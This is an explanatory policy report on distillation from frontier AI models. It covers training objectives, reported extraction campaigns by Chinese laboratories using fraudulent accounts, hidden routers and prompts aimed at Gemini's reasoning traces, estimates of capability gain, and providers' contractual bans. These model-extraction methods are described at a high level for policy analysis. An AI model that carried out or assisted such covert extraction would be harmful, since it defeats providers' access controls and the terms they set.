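# Restricting distillation from frontier AI models to slow the spread of their capabilities

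## What distillation is and what a restriction is meant to achieve

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends questions or tasks to a capable model (the teacher) and trains a second model (the student) on the responses. The technique is about twenty years old, and AI developers use it widely. Since 2025, American developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models without permission. Companies, think tanks and the US government have responded with usage bans, customer checks, technical changes and threats of sanctions.

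Companies usually sell access to a frontier model through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns the model's output. The model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, also called parameters) stay on the provider's computers, but a customer could use any output to train another model. A restriction therefore has to stop some customers from training on outputs that all customers receive.

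### Where a teacher enters training

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in text from enormous datasets, including much of the public internet. Post-training then refines it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates high-quality example solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it attempts hard problems, and training reinforces the attempts that an automatic check finds correct. Good fine-tuning helps the model solve more of the RLVR problems, which gives it more successes to learn from. Developers can also add the model's writing after this training to the next model's pre-training data.

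A stronger model can help at each of these points. CNAS lists four ways it can help. The table lists five because it separates asking for a solution from asking for a new problem.

| The teacher's job | What the student's developer receives | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | Finished solutions to chosen prompts | Pre-training and SFT |
| Writing reasoning traces | The steps before the final answer | Pre-training and SFT |
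| Inventing tasks | New problems, scenarios and plans | All stages |
| Cleaning data | Verdicts on duplicates, errors and weak text | Pre-training and SFT |
| Grading attempts | A score for the student's own work | RLVR |

Chinese researchers have openly described several of these jobs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* gives examples. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems. These plans helped train a smaller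 model to do the coordinating.

Grading differs from the other methods because the developer wants only the teacher's verdict, so the teacher's text doesn't have to enter the student's training data. CNAS points out that checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, but judging whether someone has moved an entire codebase into another programming language with every connected feature intact takes a highly capable model.

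Researchers disagree about how much distillation helps. Beren, a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils from other models, thinks its effect is oversold. Beren argues that teacher data mostly provides a "cold start", an initial foothold on a type of problem, while the large gains come from RLVR, in which the student learns from its own attempts. The argument is strong for answers and reasoning traces in mathematics or coding, where a program can check the student's work. It is weaker for work that no program can check, because a developer may then also want a frontier model to judge the student's attempts during RLVR.

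### Two training objectives

In its classical form, distillation teaches the student the teacher's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked mainly with classifiers, networks that sort an input into one of several classes. Such a network computes a score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

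The number $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities on wrong answers become large enough to learn from. These probabilities carry information. A good image classifier very rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but it makes that mistake far more often than it mistakes a BMW for a carrot.

On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Hinton and his co-authors then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against guessing 3, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to 3 for images of other digits.

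Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the method over to models that produce text. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_j$ for the token (a word or piece of a word) at position $j$, $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before it, $V$ for the vocabulary, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the student's. Matching the distribution means minimising

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\sum_{j}\sum_{k \in V} q(y_j = k \mid x, y_{<j})\,\log p_\theta(y_j = k \mid x, y_{<j})$$

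The sum runs over every token that could come next at every position, and it is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The alternative is to let the teacher write a complete text $\hat{y}$ and train the student to reproduce it:

$$L_{\text{imitate}} = -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x) = -\sum_j \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples written by the teacher. Ideally the student would learn the teacher's probability for every possible complete text, but there are far too many to add up, so Kim and Rush substituted a single text for each input that the teacher rated highly. In German-to-English translation, that text held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Students that imitated the teacher's text still did better on English-to-German than students that matched its word probabilities, and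 about equally well on Thai-to-English.

A one-line example shows what each objective needs from an API. Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is", and suppose that the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.96, Sydney 0.03 and Melbourne 0.01. To match the distribution, the developer minimises

$$-\left(0.96\log p_\theta(\text{Canberra}) + 0.03\log p_\theta(\text{Sydney}) + 0.01\log p_\theta(\text{Melbourne})\right)$$

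and so needs the API to return the probabilities, in a real case for as much of the vocabulary as possible. To imitate the text, the developer minimises $-\log p_\theta(\text{Canberra})$, and the API need only return the word "Canberra". A provider can withhold the numbers. It cannot withhold the word and still have a product.

Sending the same prompt repeatedly also narrows the gap between the two. If the API draws its answers at random from the teacher's distribution, a developer who sends the prompt a hundred times will see "Sydney" about three times. The developer also doesn't need to start with correct answers. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, notes that source texts are enough because the teacher produces the translations.

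Current disputes mostly concern the second objective. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) traces how the word "distillation" has widened from matching a model's probabilities to training on its answers, its reasoning traces where available, and its verdicts when used as a judge.

### Theft, permission and ordinary practice

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the full model immediately, while a distiller has only a collection of examples and must still train a model of its own. Reuters noted in the same review that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. However, CNAS stresses that distillation bypasses the security measures protecting a model's weights, because it requires no access to the weights.

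Sokhansanj objects to calling distillation theft. The distiller cannot see inside the model, and copyright, patent and trade secret law all apply poorly because the distiller mostly receives what any customer could receive. In his view, the clearest illegality is in how distillers gain access, such as by using false identities or returning after the provider has closed their account.

The training works the same way with or without permission. Laboratories distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as the image-model company Black Forest Labs did for its open-weight releases (models whose parameters anyone can download and run). OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do something similar. Unlicensed distillation also happens outside China. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree, and that AI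 companies generally distil one another's models.

A restriction therefore has to define prohibited distillation by something other than the technique, and the proposed definitions differ. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains Anthropic's term "illicit distillation" as covert, industrial-scale copying of a model's capabilities without authorisation, whoever does it. CNAS reserves "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised access that serves a foreign adversary or an entity under its jurisdiction. An American start-up that copied a model's capabilities through a thousand fake accounts would meet Anthropic's definition but not CNAS's.

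### Three aims that policy debates merge

Capability nonproliferation is policy meant to prevent or delay the spread of an AI capability to particular actors. The term comes from arms control. The usual measures apply to the model itself or the hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists six: securing model weights, securing algorithmic secrets, restricting access to a limited set of users, limiting open release, making models run only on specific hardware, and making models resist further training. Restricting distillation extends the idea to a model's outputs. It is closest to restricting access, except that the provider still wants to sell to nearly everyone.

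Whose progress a restriction is meant to slow, and in which capabilities, depends on its purpose. For many in Washington, the purpose is a national lead. The relevant measure is then the capability lag, the time between the first model reaching a level of capability and a rival's model matching it. Only foreign rivals matter for this purpose, and broad skills such as coding matter as much as dangerous ones.

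A second purpose is to keep dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, from anyone who might misuse them. Nationality matters much less for this purpose, since an American company that distilled such a skill with permission and published the weights would do more damage than a Chinese laboratory that kept its student model private. Sokhansanj argues that anyone who cites this purpose should first establish whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities or removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help.

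A restriction may also be meant to protect the laboratories' revenue. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes the worry at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that imitations could undercut them on price and take their customers. A cheap imitation of a harmless writing assistant threatens only this revenue, whether the imitator is Chinese or American. Sokhansanj would limit public support for this aim to enforcing access rules, arguing that the laboratories themselves learned from published research, open-source software and other people's writing.

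Politicians mix the three aims. Representative Bill Huizenga, who proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, cited Chinese economic coercion, stolen intellectual property, and the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model in a single statement. The companies have reason to welcome this, because a rule that Congress passes for national security also protects their sales. Someone judging a proposal can separate the aims by asking whether it would also restrict domestic competitors, and whether it covers every output or only dangerous skills.

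### Why delay is the measure, and where chips come in

No restriction on outputs can keep a capability from a well-funded rival permanently. The rival keeps the examples it has already collected and can reuse them, which a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters is the attraction of distillation, since each query is expensive. Once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability, others can distil from that developer's model, according to CNAS. Rivals also have alternatives to distillation. Beren expects that Chinese laboratories could pay domestic experts to write training examples, as American laboratories already do, and thinks they distil mainly because it is far cheaper.

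The most a restriction can achieve is delay. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reaches the same conclusion about a related measure, securing algorithms and training data under an international halt. This would delay a prohibited project at first but give no lasting assurance that the project had stopped advancing. A delay of months can be useful, but only if someone uses it to build safeguards. Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of a model protection bill covered in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, argued that each month of delay provides time to do so.

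There is some evidence, though thin, that restricting distillation causes delay. In November 2026 The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 that month but had not done so. One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI did not immediately comment. The same week, it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches models three or four times its size.

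That person also expected new American limits on computing power to delay the launch further, which makes the case harder to interpret. Unrestricted distillation weakens such limits, because a laboratory short of chips can use American ones for the price of a subscription. Generating the teacher's text can take more computing power than any other step in distillation, as *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) reports for translation models, and when the teacher is behind an API, that work runs on the provider's chips. The student's developer still needs its own chips for training.

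Restrictions on distillation and on computing also affect different stages of development. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that measures against distillation have a nearer-term effect because they affect the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing affect the large pre-training runs that flagship models need. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, expect the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access altogether. Each restriction probably makes the other more valuable, because the alternatives to learning from a teacher model, chiefly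 generating and checking one's own training data, use computing power.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to the measures of 2026

The issue came to public attention in January 2025, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time at a much lower price. Within days, OpenAI said it had seen evidence of distillation from its models. Sceptics have pointed ever since to DeepSeek's own paper, which, as Beren notes, also describes a version that learned to reason through RLVR alone, without any initial reasoning examples.

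The accusations became more specific in February 2026, when Anthropic named three Chinese laboratories and published figures for their use of its Claude models. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously advanced Huizenga's bill, and the White House issued a memorandum on the subject, NSTM-4. The administration promised a crackdown and singled out China. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reported that China was narrowing the gap with the United States at the time.

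In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Moonshot denied it and credited changes to the model's architecture. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that sanctions were an option.

On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the claims as groundless, called distillation common practice worldwide, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as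 a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. But two people who know the Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

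## Estimating how much a rival gains from a teacher model

American developers have published counts of the exchanges (a prompt and the model's reply) that they attribute to unauthorised distillation. These counts are the main public evidence of its scale, and they come from companies that want it stopped. Estimating a rival's capability gain from them takes several further steps, and the evidence gets weaker at each one.

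### The campaigns that companies have disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. The company says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 exchanges per account. It attributes each campaign to a specific laboratory "with high confidence", based mainly on account metadata and network traces.

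MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. It sought capabilities in software tool use and agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs code over many steps. Anthropic says it noticed the campaign before it ended. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges, which covered agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision and models that operate a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. It asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, and rewrite politically sensitive questions to pass Chinese censorship.

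Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. In a letter to senators and White House officials, it alleged that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*). Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, dates the campaign from April 22 to June 5, 2026, an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day. The main targets were again software engineering and agentic reasoning. Alibaba had no comment.

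Google's published case is much smaller. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes over 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Google didn't name the actor, but said that such attempts came from companies and researchers around the world. It also said that its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. The figure is therefore a count of attempts, and the attackers may have obtained few of the traces.

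OpenAI's accusation is more about methods than volume. In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, seen by Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. It said DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI also described the use of unauthorised resellers.

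DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about the memo. The Chinese embassy in Washington also did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. When the journal *Nature* reviewed DeepSeek's R1 paper in 2025, its researchers responded to the earlier accusation about that model. They said that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web data, including any AI-generated text already there. Moonshot's denial in July concerned a separate accusation about Kimi K3.

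### From exchanges to tokens and dollars

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, converted Anthropic's February counts of exchanges into tokens. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for MiniMax and Moonshot and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, which roughly matches Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges multiplied by his assumed range.

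This estimate depends heavily on the assumed number of tokens per exchange. Long exchanges are plausible for agentic coding, where a single request may contain a large part of a codebase, but a request to grade one short answer could use far fewer tokens. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the two campaigns would total only about 16 billion tokens.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens (800,000 examples of about 8,000 tokens each). The table applies Lambert's range to every disclosed campaign, including those he did not estimate, and divides each result by 6.4 billion tokens.

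| Campaign | Alleged exchanges or prompts | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 each | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, on Claude | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot, on Claude | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax, on Claude | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 |
| Alibaba, on Claude | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 45–113 |
| Unnamed actor, on Gemini | 100,000 | 1–2.5 billion | 0.2–0.4 |

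CNAS makes a similar comparison but, by these figures, overstates the result when it concludes that the volume would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three laboratories in Anthropic's February report. MiniMax's volume exceeds R1's dataset by between one and two orders of magnitude, Moonshot's by about one at most, and DeepSeek's is smaller than the dataset.

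The comparison is also between raw traffic and a finished dataset. Lambert notes that most distillation uses many of the teacher's tokens to process and refine existing data, and yields only a few good training tokens. R1's 6.4 billion tokens were those left after DeepSeek selected its examples, and most came from DeepSeek's own model. A fairer comparison may be the 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's institute. He thinks enlarging such a dataset tenfold is reasonable, and the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns could have supplied that much.

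The cost is easier to bound. In January 2025, OpenAI's list price for o1 was $60 per million output tokens, so 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $9 million to $24 million. At the $2.20 per million DeepSeek charged for R1, they would cost $330,000 to $880,000. The actual bill for Claude is unknown. Some of the tokens would be input, which providers usually sell for less than output, and resellers may charge less than the list price.

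Even the higher range is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, which CNAS puts at hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is not small compared with the cost of R1. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware cost of training R1 was about $1 million, on top of about $5 million to pre-train its base model, V3. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments.

FDD suggests that DeepSeek may have used Western models in place of its own hardware, which would make its low reported costs misleading. But Epoch AI found the reported cost of V3 consistent with the model's design and its 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. If anything, the chips ran inefficiently. Fine-tuning, where a teacher's answers would most obviously be used, had a negligible cost. Distillation may have improved R1, but it is a poor explanation for V3's low training cost.

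### What experiments show about the gain

In an early experiment, reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving showed that the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style and structure without its knowledge. Imitation worked better when the data targeted one narrow task, but the researchers concluded that a developer would gain more from improving the base model.

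By 2025 the base models were much stronger, and teachers had begun to produce long reasoning traces. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model, then chose 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped.

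Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on the AIME, hardly better than training on the selected 1,000, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 36.7%. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of what a distiller gains. The experiment also suggests that the teacher's examples mostly drew out mathematical ability Qwen already had, since a thousand examples can't contain much mathematics. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

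Larger collections can still bring some further benefit. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models. The scores below are for the AIME, MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
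| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept 91% of R1's AIME score and 87% of its GPQA score. It was also much smaller relative to R1 than the table suggests, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The smallest student kept most of R1's MATH score but less than half of its AIME and GPQA scores. Epoch AI's notes are inconsistent about the training method, with one describing access to R1's probabilities and another describing 800,000 examples of text. DeepSeek's paper describes fine-tuning on the text, which a customer could also do using text obtained through an API.

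Epoch AI then estimated that, without a teacher, the students would have needed several times as much pre-training to reach the same scores on GPQA, and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. This gap suggests that distillation works much better for some skills than for others, so Epoch AI looked for evidence across broader sets of tests. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models they were distilled from and only somewhat worse, though they do poorly on tests of factual recall.

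From this, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make training several times more efficient in its use of computing power. It also estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A threefold gain in efficiency, for example, would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to just over threefold. Epoch AI doubts that distillation could close the whole gap, and it calls its evidence patchy. Reductions in tokens and parameters are hard to convert into savings in computing power.

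### When a teacher beats ordinary training

Most of these results come from one student at a time. Busbridge, Shidani, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained many teachers and students, from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts the student's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better:

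$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens on which it learns from the teacher. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments.

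Everything after the first $L_T$ is the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's. The last bracket, and so the gap, shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The factor $1/L_T^{c_0}$ grows as the teacher improves, because a very good teacher is harder for a small student to imitate. The middle factor adjusts for how strong the teacher is relative to what the student could have learned alone.

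A better teacher can produce a worse student. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer replaces a teacher whose loss is 2.30 with one whose loss is 2.20, and that the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's grows from 0.10 to 0.25. The student's loss then rises from 2.40 to 2.45.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only when the student's computing budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses that justify training it. A developer that would have to train a teacher for a single student generally does better to train the student directly. With enough data and computing power, ordinary training matches distillation even when a teacher is already available.

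A laboratory that distils from Claude easily meets the condition about the teacher, because Anthropic has already paid to train Claude. The threshold matters more for policy because it implies that a teacher helps less as the student's developer acquires more computing power. However, the experiments used the teacher's full output probabilities during pre-training, and the students were far smaller than a frontier model. Nobody has shown that the same thresholds apply to a large model that learns from a teacher's written output after pre-training.

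### Why estimates of the benefit differ

CNAS infers mainly from Chinese laboratories' efforts to distill models that the benefit is large. It argues that these capable, well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation were not worthwhile. Their effort is good evidence that they expect some return, but much weaker evidence of the size of that return, because the effort may be cheap. A campaign costing several million dollars would be worthwhile even if it improved a flagship model only slightly. The reseller networks that carry much of the traffic also serve many ordinary customers, so the laboratories bear only part of the networks' cost.

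CNAS cites people in China as further evidence. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. CNAS also points to China's weak industry for expert-written training data, which could leave laboratories dependent on American models.

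A commentator for the newsletter Interconnected, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, agrees about the data shortage. One team told him that it had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality poor. But he expects the loss of distillation to be only a temporary setback, since a data industry needs little capital and would grow once there was demand. He thinks independent laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would suffer most, because laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. Anthropic's allegation against Alibaba, which became public later, fits this explanation badly, because Alibaba has plenty of its own data and is accused of the largest campaign. The allegation fits better with Beren's view that laboratories distil mainly to save money.

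CNAS relies on Lambert's estimate, but Lambert is less impressed by the scale. He thinks 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he doesn't consider distillation crucial to the Chinese laboratories' post-training results. Researchers have often found that adding a particular teacher's outputs made a student worse, for reasons they could not predict. Lambert also agrees with Beren that much of the final performance now comes from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

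In its reconstruction of R1, Epoch AI estimates that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during its main phase of reinforcement learning, 5 to 13 times Lambert's figure for the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns. Buying 2 trillion tokens at o1's price would have cost about $120 million.

In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert suggests that a teacher helps most when a laboratory enters a new field, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark, where American models are far ahead. The laboratory can have a frontier model answer a set of prompts and fine-tune its own model on the answers. This gives it a starting point, but it still has to generate and filter more data and carry out extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts,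 an open collection of reasoning data, have struggled to improve their recipes by switching to stronger teachers. This resembles the effect that Busbridge and colleagues measured in much smaller models.

He also doubts the White House's account of Kimi K3. Given when the models appeared, he thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 probably had no impact as a teacher on K3, though it could help later models. The timing doesn't rule out that Moonshot learned from earlier versions of Claude.

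The number of exchanges is hardest to defend as a measure of benefit in DeepSeek's case. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's most powerful. He thinks its use of Claude may have been closer to what every AI company does. Lambert calls the likely effect on DeepSeek's next model negligible and suspects that a small team ran the queries as an experiment.

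The small number of grading requests supports his view. If R1's reinforcement learning used the batch sizes that Epoch AI assumes, the model made about 520 million attempts at problems. Claude could have graded only 0.03% of them, even if all 150,000 exchanges had been used for grading.

Still, the small count doesn't prove that DeepSeek gained little from American models. The s1 experiment found large gains from 1,000 well-chosen examples, although DeepSeek needed such examples less because it already had a model that could reason. Anthropic's figure also covers only what Anthropic detected on its own models. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models too, and Epoch AI mentions an analysis of characteristic words and phrases suggesting that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such evidence, because it has heard similar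 suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House concedes that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but warns that they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that the first claim no longer consistently holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Lambert similarly recalls that Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good internal distillation. When a student overtakes its teacher, part of its ability must come from its developer's own work, which makes the teacher's contribution harder to estimate.

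The boldest estimate comes from Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy. He said in July 2026 that the American lead of six to nine months could have been 12 to 18 without distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). By that estimate, distillation has halved the lead. Chhabra gave the figure in a panel discussion, and his company benefits if officials believe it. Lambert doubts that anyone could easily measure distillation's benefit as a difference in time.

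### Why nobody can isolate the effect yet

A direct test would train the same Chinese base model twice under identical conditions, once with the teacher's data and once without, and compare the results. According to CNAS, outsiders can't do this because they lack the laboratory's base model, its private training data, and the teacher's outputs, which are scattered across the American companies that served the requests. Even with all three, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The answer might also soon be out of date, because a teacher probably has a different effect when it grades solutions of 10 million tokens than when it grades solutions of 10,000.

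Comparing finished models doesn't show how much a rival gained from distillation. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science benchmarks than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This could be because coding and scientific skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese laboratories, with limited resources, concentrated on the skills that customers pay for. Checking whether MiniMax improved most in the skills it took from Claude runs into the same difficulty. A laboratory tends to send queries about the skills it is already working hardest on, and those would probably have improved faster anyway.

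Someone designing a restriction also needs to estimate its effect, which is the difference between the distilled model and the one the laboratory would have built without access to the teacher. A laboratory that lost access would spend the money and time on substitutes, such as paying experts, buying computing power or using another model. If those substitutes are any good, the effect of the restriction is smaller than the full value of the teacher's data, which is measured by removing the data and changing nothing else.

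Smaller studies could reduce the uncertainty. CNAS recommends controlled experiments across several methods and model sizes, closer study of what Chinese developers say among themselves, and an investigation of the resellers to find traffic that the American companies miss. Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, to examine which kinds of access contribute most to dangerous capabilities. He would delay stronger measures until such work shows a meaningful risk, whereas CNAS considers the existing evidence sufficient to act. An experiment at moderate scale could test both positions if it used student models that started close to their teacher in capability, because nearly all published results come from students that started far behind.

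## Deciding which uses of model outputs to forbid

A restriction on distillation has to specify what conduct it forbids, whom it binds, whether small amounts count, and who is exempt. Companies, think tanks and Congress have made these choices differently. Under some of their wordings, a university that trains a small model on answers from one honestly opened account commits the same violation as a laboratory that uses thousands of fake ones.

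### What the companies' terms forbid

The oldest bans are in contracts. By March 2023, OpenAI (2023) prohibited customers from using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Business Terms* contain a similar clause and also ban "model extraction or stealing attacks". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to consumers, also bar people from collecting output automatically. A 2025 OpenAI services agreement bars using output to develop competing models "except for a Permitted Exception", so OpenAI can allow some uses while keeping the general ban.

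Anthropic's Commercial Terms, reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, prohibit customers from accessing the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. Customers also may not help anyone else do this. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, contain the same ban. In 2025, Google's terms for the Gemini API also barred customers from using the service to develop competing models.

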